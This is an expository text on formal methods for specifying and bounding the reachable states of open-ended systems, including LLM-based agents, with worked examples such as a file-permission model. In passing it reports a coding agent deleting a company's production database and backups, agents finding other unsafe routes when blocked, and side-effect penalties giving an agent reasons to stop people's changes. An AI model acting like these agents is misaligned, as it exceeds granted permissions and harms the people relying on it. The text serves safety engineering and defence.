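# Formal methods for specifying and bounding the reachable states of open-ended systems

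## States, transitions and what makes a system open-ended

Formal methods are techniques for describing a computer system, or a machine under computer control, mathematically and then proving statements about that description. One of their main uses is to show that a system can never reach a condition its designers have ruled out, such as two trains on one stretch of track or a lift moving with its doors open. This requires writing down the unacceptable conditions and showing that no input or sequence of steps leads to any of them.

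Specifying and bounding the reachable states of a small closed device is fairly easy, because an engineer can list every case. It is much harder for an open-ended system, one whose inputs, running time, size or design have no bound fixed in advance. Examples include operating systems, cars in traffic and software agents that use a language model to choose their actions. Program verification, control theory and safety engineering each have their own tools and vocabulary, but the tools rest on the same few ideas.

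### States, runs and the environment

A state is everything about a system at one moment that affects what it can do next. For a lift, the state includes the position of the car, whether the doors are open, whether the motor is running and which buttons are lit, but not the colour of the carpet. A transition is a step from one state to another, such as the doors closing. A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and moves from each state to the next by a transition. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run as infinite, repeating the last state for ever when a program stops, so that finished and unfinished runs can be handled in the same way.

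The environment is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and that the designer does not control. For the lift, that means the passengers. Because a passenger may press any button or none, several transitions can leave the same state, and many runs can begin from one starting state. The reachable set contains all the states that the system can enter from its starting states under any permitted input. An unacceptable state is one that the specification forbids, such as "motor running, doors open". That state can be described for any lift, but a lift meets the specification only if the state is outside its reachable set.

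### Safety, liveness and invariants

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the standard names for two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the lift never moves with its doors open", and a liveness property states that something must happen, such as "every call is eventually answered". Lamport later traced the pair to Robert Floyd's 1967 work, which proved that a program stops only with a right answer and that it does stop. Most programs made of cooperating processes are not supposed to stop, so Lamport needed something more general. Lamport and Schneider, in *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That*, describe safety properties as asserting that the program never enters "an unacceptable state".

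Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. They take a property to be a set P of infinite runs, and a system has the property if all its runs lie in P. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

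Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. A camera in the lift shaft would record the moment the car moved with its doors open. No finite recording can show that a call will never be answered, since the lift might still come. Adding a deadline, as in "the lift answers every call within 60 seconds", turns the requirement into a safety property, because a clock can show the moment of failure. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

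*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes the same split for AI agents. It defines safety as agents never entering globally invalid or harmful states, even under adversarial conditions, and liveness as eventual progress towards a goal. A lift that never moves satisfies the safety requirement about its doors, so proving that a system avoids unacceptable states doesn't show that it is useful.

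An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state. Lamport's own example has one process putting messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, while another process takes messages out. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Take b = 10 and suppose, for simplicity, that checking the buffer and moving a message happen in one step. The buffer starts empty, so the condition is true at the start. The sender adds a message only when n is below 10 and the receiver removes one only when n is above 0, so every step preserves the condition. A condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves is an inductive invariant. The argument covers a run of ten steps and a run of ten billion equally well, and it never lists a run. (Lamport keeps the check and the move as separate steps, and his proof then needs extra assertions about the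 counters that the two processes share.)

### Four ways of being open-ended

People call a system open-ended for at least four reasons, and each causes a different difficulty.

Unlimited input is the most familiar source of open-endedness. A program that reads documents of any length has no complete list of inputs to check, whereas a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display does.

A system that runs indefinitely can still have few states. A traffic-light controller, for example, may have a dozen states and run for decades. If a sensor gives it one of two readings at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible input sequences after a hundred steps, but still only a dozen states. Checking states instead of runs therefore takes the same work however long the controller stays on.

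A system with unlimited memory or an unlimited number of components, such as a network that any number of computers may join, has infinitely many states, so they cannot all be checked one by one. Lamport's 1977 method already allowed for such systems, because he did not assume that a program has finitely many variables or that a variable has finitely many possible values.

The last way a system can be open-ended is that its design changes after deployment. A vendor might update the software, an operator might swap the language model inside an agent, or a program might rewrite its own code. Such a change alters the system's transitions, so a proof about the old transitions may not hold for the new ones.

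A real system can be open-ended in several ways at once. A coding agent may read any text its tools return, work for as long as its operator lets it, create files without a fixed limit and run on a different language model next month.

### Why testing does not settle the question

The obvious alternative to proof is to run the system many times and observe what it does. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to one small component, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A circuit that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months. But a present-day processor multiplies 64-bit integers, and testing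 all 2¹²⁸ pairs at that speed would take around 10²² years.

A multiplier has no memory of earlier inputs and no other process to interfere with it. Lamport pointed out that when several processes run concurrently, the number of possible orderings alone makes exhaustive testing impossible. For example, two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

Tests settle a claim about the cases they cover. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, so Dijkstra was a little too strong in concluding that testing can be used to reveal bugs but "never to show their absence". On a system with unlimited inputs, however, any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many cases untested. The system will meet only a tiny share of those cases in its lifetime,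 but Dijkstra argued that nobody knows in advance which share that will be, so it has to be right on all of them.

Bounded model checking, which tries every run up to a fixed length, leaves a similar gap because it misses any error that first occurs beyond that length. Cousot groups it with testing for this reason in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*.

### A set that separates

The goal is to show that the set of reachable states, R, and the set of unacceptable states, U, have no state in common. Computing R exactly is usually impractical, and no algorithm can do it for every program. *Abstract interpretation* (Monniaux, 2011) lists the concessions that make analysis possible: requiring human help, restricting the class of programs, assuming finite memory, checking only a finite number of steps, allowing false alarms, or missing some errors.

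Most of the methods find a set O that contains the set of reachable states, R, and does not overlap the set of unacceptable states, U. R therefore cannot overlap U, and there is no need to compute R. Cousot draws this as a bundle of curves, one for each possible execution, inside a band that avoids a forbidden zone. The band can have a much simpler shape than the bundle.

For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and the environment adds either 6 or 10 at each step, forever. The reachable states are 0, 6, 10, 12, 16, 18, 20 and so on, with irregular gaps at the beginning. Suppose also that 7 is unacceptable, and let O be the set of even numbers. Zero is even, and adding 6 or 10 to an even number gives an even number, so O contains every reachable state. Since 7 is not in O, the counter can never reach it, even though it has infinitely many states and runs.

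Now suppose that 8 is the unacceptable value. The counter cannot reach 8, but O contains it because 8 is even, so checking O raises a false alarm. A smaller set can avoid this, but it must exclude 2 as well as 8, because 2 + 6 = 8. The set of even numbers other than 2 and 8 works because no step from inside it leads out.

An O that is too small does more damage. Suppose an engineer watches the counter on a day when the environment adds 6 every time, and takes O to be the multiples of 6. That set does not contain 20, so the engineer declares 20 unreachable, but two additions of 10 reach it. An engineer can clear a false alarm by spending an afternoon refining O, but a missing state makes the proof worthless, and the conclusion shows no sign of the error. Cousot therefore requires O to be a superset of what the system can do, and treats a method without that guarantee as incorrect.

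Requiring a set that every step preserves does not, in principle, limit which safe systems can be proved safe. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), a paper on hardware verification, states the standard equivalence that a system is safe exactly when some inductive invariant excludes all its bad states. For a safe system, the reachable set is always such an invariant. The difficulty is finding an invariant in a form small enough to write down and check.

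### The file-permission example

A software agent can be cut down to a model small enough to enumerate by hand. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, reduce an agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, and the file-permission example has three of them:

- W: the agent may write to production, the live system that customers use.
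- C: a human has confirmed.
- H: production was changed without confirmation. Once true, this fact stays true.

All three start false. The unacceptable states are those in which H is true. The agent has four actions and may try them in any order:

- ask: the environment may make C true, or may leave it false.
- grant: makes W true.
- write: makes H true if W is true and C is false, and otherwise changes none of the three facts.
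- halt: ends the run and changes none of the three facts.

Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations.

| W | C | H | Reachable? | Shortest way there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | yes | starting state |
| false | true | false | yes | ask, and the human confirms |
| true | false | false | yes | grant |
| true | true | false | yes | ask with confirmation, then grant |
| true | false | true | yes, unacceptable | grant, write |
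| true | true | true | yes, unacceptable | grant, write, then ask with confirmation |
| false | false | true | no | none |
| false | true | true | no | none |

The agent can reach six of the eight states, and two of the six have H true. The last two rows are out of reach because H becomes true only while W is true, and no action makes W false again. None of the four actions leads from any of the six reachable states to a seventh, so the list is complete. In the sixth row, the human confirms after the damage is done, and H stays true anyway. The count does not depend on which language model picks the actions, since the model of the system lets the agent pick any action at any time.

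Fact H has a real counterpart. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says a coding agent deleted the small software company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions, and that the provider's interface had no confirmation step. In the terms of the example, W was true and C was false, so one write was enough to make H true.

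### Restrict, over-approximate or enforce

There are three broad strategies for getting a separating set, and the example is small enough to try each of them.

A designer can remove the bad transition, for example by making grant work only when C is already true. The reachable set then shrinks to three states: nothing true, C alone, and W with C. The condition "H is false, and W is true only if C is true" holds at the start, and every action preserves it. However, the agent cannot even hold write permission while it waits for an answer.

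An analyst can instead leave the design alone and over-approximate it by computing a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. No such set can show that the original agent is safe, because that agent can reach H. For the restricted agent, an over-approximation can raise a false alarm. Suppose the analyst drops C from the model to save effort. Grant might now succeed at any time, since C might be true, and write might then set H, since C might be false. The resulting set contains the same six states as the table, including two unacceptable ones that the restricted agent cannot reach. Putting C back in the model removes the false alarm. The opposite mistake is to use the three-state set for the original agent, perhaps because the human confirmed first in every test. That set contains no unacceptable state, but it omits the state in which only W is true, from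 which one write makes H true.

The remaining strategy is to enforce the limit at run time, with a filter that checks each proposed action and blocks write whenever W is true and C is false. The agent can then reach four states, none with H true, and it may hold write permission while it waits. This guarantee depends on the filter having the right values of W and C, and on every write passing through it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to ask first does not provide this guarantee. Techzine makes this point about the PocketOS deletion, where the rules in prompts and configurations did not work as enforceable controls. An instruction may make the agent less likely to choose write, but the transition is still possible, so the reachable set still has six states.

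## Writing down which states are unacceptable

In the file-permission example, the model already defined the unacceptable states as those in which H is true. On a real project, someone has to turn a requirement like "customers must not lose their data" into an equally definite condition. If that condition is wrong, a correct proof that the agent never violates it gives what *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls false assurance.

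### From losses to unsafe actions

Safety engineers often use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the early part of this work. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for people starting on a real project. STPA is based on Leveson's view, summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses.

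The purpose is stated as a list of losses, which are outcomes that the people involved want to prevent. An aircraft example from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) lists death or serious injury, "unacceptable" damage, the cost of delays, and profit lost through a damaged reputation. Analysts then derive hazards from the losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to losses under worst-case environmental conditions. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* gives the example of a chemical reactor with a toxic catalyst, where one loss is that people die from exposure and the matching hazard is that the toxic chemical escapes. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and who is nearby. The designers do not control those, but they can do something about the escape. In the file-permission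 example, the loss is that customers lose data and the hazard is that production has changed without a human's agreement.

The control structure records who can command what, and what information comes back. Here, a human confirms, the agent writes, and the database returns a result. Analysts then examine how each command could be unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists commands that a controller fails to give when necessary, gives when unnecessary, or gives at the wrong time, and also discusses commands that last for the wrong length of time. According to the paper, timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to handle when an AI system acts much faster than the people supervising it. Applying these categories to the write action gives the following.

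| How the command is unsafe | Example for "write" | Fact the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The agent writes without confirmation | Whether a human has confirmed (C) |
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves a security hole unpatched | Whether a patch is due |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent writes after the human has changed their mind | Whether the confirmation still holds |
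| Wrong duration | The agent stops halfway through a change | Whether a change is incomplete |

The three-fact model covers only the top row of the table. Its designer may have good reasons to leave out the other rows, but the table at least makes the omission deliberate.

Engineers have begun to use STPA on AI agents and the tools around them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find constraints on an agent's tool calls, then enforcing them by tracking where data may flow. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses a language model to do hazard analysis. One hazard it identifies is already almost a formula: the software emails out a report while validation errors are unresolved.

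### Choosing facts that someone can check

An analyst turns a hazard into a formula by picking facts that determine whether the hazard is present and joining them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For the reactor, the rule "catalyst flows only while cooling water flows" becomes catalyst → water. The unacceptable states are those where catalyst ∧ ¬water is true.

A specification can easily refer to what the controller believes when the hazard depends on what is true. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft computer that disables the thruster in mid-air because it wrongly believes the craft is on the ground. If "landing" means that the computer believes the craft has landed, the requirement "the thruster is disabled only after landing" holds throughout the accident.

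The fact therefore has to come from a measurement, and since measurements have errors, the formula needs a margin. Suppose the reactor is dangerous above 10 bar and its pressure gauge is accurate to within 0.3 bar. The formula should require a reading of at most 9.7 bar, which guarantees a true pressure of at most 10. This margin sometimes causes false alarms, because a harmless pressure of 9.6 bar can read as 9.9.

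Some requirements refer to quantities that cannot be measured directly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that safeguards on a frontier AI model must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. An analyst would have to substitute something measurable for those capabilities, such as scores on a fixed set of tests, and a proof would then be about the scores. It is disputed whether harm in the physical world can be formalised at all.

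### Turning order into state

"No write before confirmation" is a requirement about order, which a snapshot of W and C does not show. An agent can take write permission and write either before or after it gets confirmation, and W and C both end up true. Only the memory fact H differs between the two cases, and it is true when the agent wrote first.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the requirement without a memory fact. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G a means that a is true now and at every later step, F a means that a is true now or at some later step, and a U b means that b is true at some point and a is true at every step until then. Let p stand for "this step changes production". The requirement is

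(¬p U C) ∨ G ¬p

The left half covers runs in which the human eventually confirms and production stays unchanged until then. The right half is needed because U requires C to become true at some point. Without it, a run in which the agent never gets a confirmation and never writes would violate the formula.

The memory fact does the same with an update rule that sets H to H ∨ (p ∧ ¬C) at each step. The requirement then reduces to G ¬H, which means that H is false in every reachable state.

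In principle this works for every safety property, since the memory could hold the entire history of the run. It is practical when the memory needs only a few values. H doubles the number of combinations from four to eight. "At most three writes per run" needs a counter with five values (0, 1, 2, 3 and "too many"), which would bring the total to 40. "Never more refunds than purchases" needs a counter with no upper limit, which makes the number of states infinite.

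### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements do not fit this form, however many memory facts an analyst adds. A property in the usual sense holds or fails for each run separately, while a policy such as "the output reveals nothing about the secret" depends on how runs relate to each other. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) drew this distinction in *Hyperproperties*. They called the second kind of requirement a hyperproperty and defined it as a set of sets of runs. Average response time over all runs is another of their examples.

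Suppose a service holds a secret number s from 0 to 3, receives a public number q from 0 to 3, and replies with the remainder when q + s is divided by 2. Neither possible reply, 0 or 1, is unacceptable in itself, but someone who sends q = 0 and gets 1 learns that s is odd.

An analyst can catch this by running two copies of the service side by side, a technique called self-composition. Both copies get the same q, each has its own secret, and a state of the pair is unacceptable if the replies differ. With q = 0 and secrets 0 and 1, the replies are 0 and 1, so the pair reaches an unacceptable state. The replies differ for 32 of the 64 ways to choose q and the two secrets. If the service instead computes the remainder of q + 2s, the secret still enters the calculation but doesn't affect the reply, so the replies match in all 64 cases.

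Running two copies of a system side by side turns a leak that shows up only when two runs are compared into ordinary reachability in the larger, combined system. Clarkson and Schneider showed that the same construction works for any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in some fixed number of finite runs. It does not work for an average over all runs. It also takes much more computation, because a system with a million states has a trillion pairs of states. For an agent built on a language model, the two copies must also share their random numbers, or they may differ for reasons unrelated to the secret.

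*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* uses information-flow control for enforcement, which avoids the doubling by labeling data and tracking the labels through the system. A simple version would reject the harmless q + 2s service because secret data enters the calculation. This over-approximation is severe for agents because a tool's output usually goes into the model's context, where it can influence everything the model does afterwards.

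### Harms that nobody listed

All of this assumes that someone has thought of the hazard. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, made an early attempt to do without the list. They proposed penalising a learning agent for cutting off states that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

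where s is the current state, b is the baseline state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, S is the set of all states and the sum runs over every state x in S. In the simplest version R(y, x) is 1 if x is reachable from y and 0 otherwise. A finer version lowers R as the number of steps grows.

Suppose a room has a door, open or closed, and a vase, intact or broken, which makes four states. From the baseline, with the vase intact, all four are reachable. They all remain reachable after the agent opens the door, because it can close it again, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase makes the two states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5, even though nobody specified that a broken vase is bad.

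The formula works less well on the file-permission example, where it gives an unauthorised write a lower penalty than an authorised one. Six of the eight states are reachable from the starting state, which is the baseline. After an unconfirmed write, only two are reachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After a confirmation, a grant and a properly authorised write, only one is reachable, so the penalty is 5/8 = 0.625. The confirmation makes the two states with H true unreachable, and the formula counts that as a loss like any other. Giving the states different weights would fix the ranking, but someone would again have to decide which states matter.

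The choice of baseline can also give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is always the starting state, the agent is penalised for irreversible changes that people make, so it has a reason to stop them. If it is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone, and it avoided both behaviours in their small simulated worlds. A full calculation still needs R for every pair of states. The formula also covers only facts in the model, so an agent whose model leaves out customers' data can delete the data without a penalty.

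### How specifications fail, and how to find out

A system can satisfy a specification simply because the specification's condition never arises. "Whenever a step changes production, a human has confirmed" is written G(p → C), where p means that the step changes production, C means that a human has confirmed, and G means that the implication holds at every step. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so an agent that never changes production because its grant action is broken satisfies this formula. Engineers call this vacuous truth. They test for it by using the model checker, a program that searches a system's states for violations, to look for a run in which p is true. If there is none, the pass is not evidence that the agent waits for confirmation. Engineers can also replace C with "false" and check again. If the formula still passes, the original result did not depend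 on C.

A related mistake is to write an implication that covers the wrong cases. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. One requirement allows manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. A typical attempt was G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X m), where a means that automatic control is selected, m means that the system permits override, and X means "at the next step". When e or h is true, the left side is false, so the implication holds even if the system permits the override that the requirement forbids. The prohibition needs a separate formula, such as G((e ∨ h) → ¬m). On average, the models translated this requirement correctly 17 per cent of the time.

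Missing cases were the most common error in the study. Another requirement is that the user who started a call can talk while the others can only listen, and many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. The file-permission example has a similar gap. Nothing in it makes C false again, so one confirmation covers every later write. If the owners meant one confirmation per write, each write has to reset C to false.

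Deliberate mutation is a way to look for such gaps. The engineer breaks the system on purpose and checks whether the specification notices. The agent with the run-time filter reaches four states, none with H true, and three mutations of it give these results:

| Deliberate fault | Reachable states | Does "H is never true" fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter ignores C | 6, two with H true | Yes |
| "Ask" makes C true even if nobody answers | 4, none with H true | No |
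| "Grant" does nothing | 2, none with H true | No |

The agent in the middle row writes to production without any human involved and still passes, because H depends on C and nothing ties C to a person. One way to fix this is to add a fact A, "a human has answered yes", which only the environment can set, and to require C → A. The bottom row is the vacuous case again.

A specification can also forbid something harmless. People find these faults by reading counterexamples, the runs that a model checker reports as violations. Suppose the engineer makes each write reset C, and the checker reports the run "ask and get a yes, grant, write, write". The database's owner may explain that the second write is a retry of the first after a network failure. In that case, the confirmation should apply to a particular change to the data rather than to a single command.

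### Language models as translators

Few people can write these formulas, so researchers have tried to automate writing them. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common approach for translating natural language into temporal logic, but it is less clear how far to trust them. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which is used to describe tasks to planning software, were semantically correct. Each translation consisted of a starting state and a goal.

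Those figures are the scores of two models in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o got 24.8 per cent right without being given examples, and Gemma 2 27B got 34.2 per cent after extra training on the task. To mark an answer, the researchers turned the generated problem and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts, filled in whatever the goal left implicit, and looked for a one-to-one match. Planning software could solve 94.4 per cent of GPT-4o's problems, so most of the wrong ones were still solvable. Many errors came from declaring types for objects in settings that have no types, and scores rose a good deal when the researchers ignored this.

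Both models are now old. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used the same equivalence check on about 60 Planetarium problems per run and allowed each model up to two repairs.

| Model | Correct with no example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

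The repairs explain little of the improvement, since the two stronger models scored at least 93 per cent on their first attempts. The problems were probably easier than in 2024. Rosa and colleagues' comparable set averaged about 18 facts per problem, while about 80 per cent of the problems in the original dataset have more than 40. Even so, the 2024 figures no longer fairly describe what language models can do on tasks like these.

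It is less clear how accurately models translate requirements into harder notations. On problems with durations and numerical quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 matched the reference answer only 7 to 25 per cent of the time, although the automatic checks accepted at least 93 per cent of their output. The strict matching could reject a correct answer written in a different form, so the true rate lies somewhere between these figures, and nobody has measured it. Rosa and colleagues also used a language model as a critic of the translations. The critic agreed with a manual review in 13 of 24 cases, little better than a coin toss.

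Newcomb and Ochoa's six language models wrote correct temporal logic formulas on the first attempt between 63 and 83 per cent of the time, but they could name their own facts. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required language models to use facts from a given list, which is necessary for a formula to fit an existing model of a system. GPT-4o was right 8.3 per cent of the time, or 14.7 per cent with five examples, mostly because it used the wrong names or invented facts. The comparison included no newer general-purpose model.

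A translator should also recognise when a requirement cannot be expressed in the formal model. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals, half of which could not be expressed with the available facts. The language models were right on 92 to 96 per cent of the goals overall, but each wrote a formula for between two and four of the 45 inexpressible ones. For a safety requirement, writing such a formula is worse than refusing, because the proof can then go ahead on a condition that nobody asked for.

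## Drawing the system boundary and modelling what lies outside it

A proof that H is never true applies to a model, and the model has to include everything that can change W, C or H. So far, the only outside behaviour in the file-permission example is that the human may or may not confirm when the agent asks. Real people also withdraw confirmations, and a real database may carry out a write some time after receiving it. Either can make a safe design unsafe.

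### Inside, outside and untrusted

To decide whether a component falls inside the system boundary, an engineer asks whether the designer can decide what it does and whether the safety argument relies on that behaviour. If both are true, the component belongs to the system and to the trusted base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anything whose behaviour the designer cannot decide is part of the environment.

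A language model is an awkward case because the designer chooses it and writes its prompt but cannot fix its output in advance. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, treat the model as untrusted, so their argument must hold whatever it does. An attacker may have written some of the web pages, documents or tool results the model reads, and Gu and Zhu do not assume that it resists them. Their trusted base is the software between the model and its tools. This software turns each request into a named action, checks its arguments, records the current state, decides whether to allow the action and logs it.

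The file-permission example divides up like this:

| Part | Status | What it may do in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Untrusted | Propose any action at any time |
| Human | Environment | Confirm, stay silent or withdraw |
| Database | Environment | Carry out a write, perhaps late |
| Filter, with its record of W and C | System, trusted | Only what its design specifies |

The system boundary has to be wide enough to include whatever the requirement is about. An engineer who draws it at the agent's network connection can prove that the agent never sends an unconfirmed write, but the owners care about what happens to the production system, which lies outside that boundary.

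### Any input, assumed input or likely input

The most cautious model of an environment allows any input at any time. A proof under this model needs no data about how people behave, and it holds even against an attacker. Gu and Zhu's guarantee, for example, covers every sequence of proposals and environment moves. But many useful systems cannot meet such a guarantee. No driving policy, for instance, can avoid every collision if other cars may swerve at any moment.

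Engineers therefore often allow only inputs that meet a stated assumption, such as "no car ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared". This lets them prove more and records what must be true outside the system. But *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the classical theory, if the assumption is violated even slightly, the guarantee no longer applies.

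A model can also give each input a probability. This suits worn parts, noisy sensors and anything else that fails at a measurable rate. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where possible, but argue that a whole language-model agent needs probabilities, because its output is sampled at random and its view of the world is imperfect. They also explain that these probabilities are hard to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical bounds, which need independent samples, do not apply directly. The probabilities must be measured again if the language model is replaced. Attacks are also hard to assign probabilities to, because an attacker searches for the one input that works instead of drawing inputs at random.

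A system with random output can still have a yes-or-no guarantee. If a component picks at random from four actions, a model that allows all four covers everything it can do. The case for a probabilistic guarantee is stronger when the requirement concerns meaning, such as whether a plan matches what the user wanted, or when a rare worst case would break any yes-or-no guarantee.

### Letting the language model choose anything

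*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) models a language model as an adversary limited only by the interface through which it calls tools, as in the file-permission example. The proof then requires no analysis of the model's weights, and it still holds with a new prompt, a hidden instruction in a document or a different language model, provided that the list of actions stays the same.

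It also makes the problem finite. In Metere's calculation, an agent with ten declared capabilities has eleven possibilities at each call, the ten plus "anything else". Eight calls give 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. A computer can enumerate these, whereas the texts that a language model might write are too numerous to list.

Assuming that the model may choose any action ignores how careful it is, so the filter may refuse actions that the model would have used well. Reducing each call to a name discards its content. Gu and Zhu give the example of a permitted action that carries a patch with a backdoor. The approach also cannot show that any work gets done, because a component that may choose any action may always choose "halt". Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents handling transactions in which blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed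 both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. A worst-case model would have included those routes.

The alternative is to check what a particular language model does. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that turns each state into a prompt, reads an action from the reply and passes the resulting behaviour to a model checker. This can verify an agent that would fail under the worst-case model. However, it works only for tasks where the agent's choice depends on the current state alone, and the result holds for one language model and one way of writing the prompt. The method therefore does not suit a coding agent whose choices depend on a long transcript, and the check would have to be repeated each time the vendor updated the model, which can be every few weeks.

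### Events that nobody can refuse

In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, which splits events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. The agent's "grant" and "write" are controllable, but the human's answer is not, even though the agent's "ask" prompted it.

Let L be all the finite runs the system can produce, K the runs the specification permits (including the beginning of every permitted run), and Σᵤ the uncontrollable events. The specification is controllable if

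KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

In words, if the system can extend a permitted run with an uncontrollable event, the extended run must also be permitted. "No write while C is false" meets this condition when writes take effect at once, because the event that violates it is always a write, which the supervisor can block. "The human never withdraws a confirmation" does not meet it, because a supervisor cannot stop the human from withdrawing one.

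*Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) states the central theorem that a supervisor can exactly enforce a specification if and only if that specification is controllable. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) notes that an uncontrollable specification always has a single largest controllable part, though it may be empty. Designers can therefore ask for the supervisor that restricts the system as little as possible.

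A supervisor can also respond only to events it observes, so *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) separates observable events from unobservable ones. If a manager withdraws a confirmation by phone and nobody records the withdrawal, the filter's record is the same as if the confirmation still stood. If unrecorded withdrawals can happen at any moment, the only safe filter is one that refuses every write.

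### Contracts between components

Another team is often responsible for ensuring that an assumption about the environment holds. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component may assume and G is what it must then ensure. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), A requires a policy service to supply valid authorisation information, and G requires an agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours satisfies G or violates A, so if the policy service fails, the agent can issue a refund of any size and still meet the contract. The paper's tool reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, and it blocks any action that would make either failure permanent.

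Contracts let engineers verify one component at a time. If component M₁ ensures property P whenever assumption A holds, and component M₂ ensures A without assuming anything, the two together ensure P. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that for communicating programs a suitable A exists whenever the combined system satisfies P. The proof uses M₂ itself as A, which saves no work, so engineers need to find a smaller A to benefit.

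*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that this rule does not support circular reasoning. Suppose a filter forwards any write that the database's validity check accepts, and the validity check accepts any write that the filter forwards. Each team can truthfully claim, "Our part passes only confirmed writes, provided that the other part does." If both parts pass an unconfirmed write, both claims are still true, because both assumptions are false. *Contracts in distributed systems* (2011) adds a "contractual implication" to logic so that promises that depend on each other take effect. This suits a buyer and a seller who each agree to act if the other does, but it would not make the filter or the database check whether a write is confirmed.

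A circular argument can be sound if each part relies only on what the other did at earlier steps, and neither has passed an unconfirmed write at the start. The first unconfirmed write would then need an earlier one, so there can't be any. This reasoning works for safety properties but not for liveness. If the agent will act once the human replies, and the human will reply once the agent acts, both may wait for ever.

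### The safety game, with a confirmation that expires

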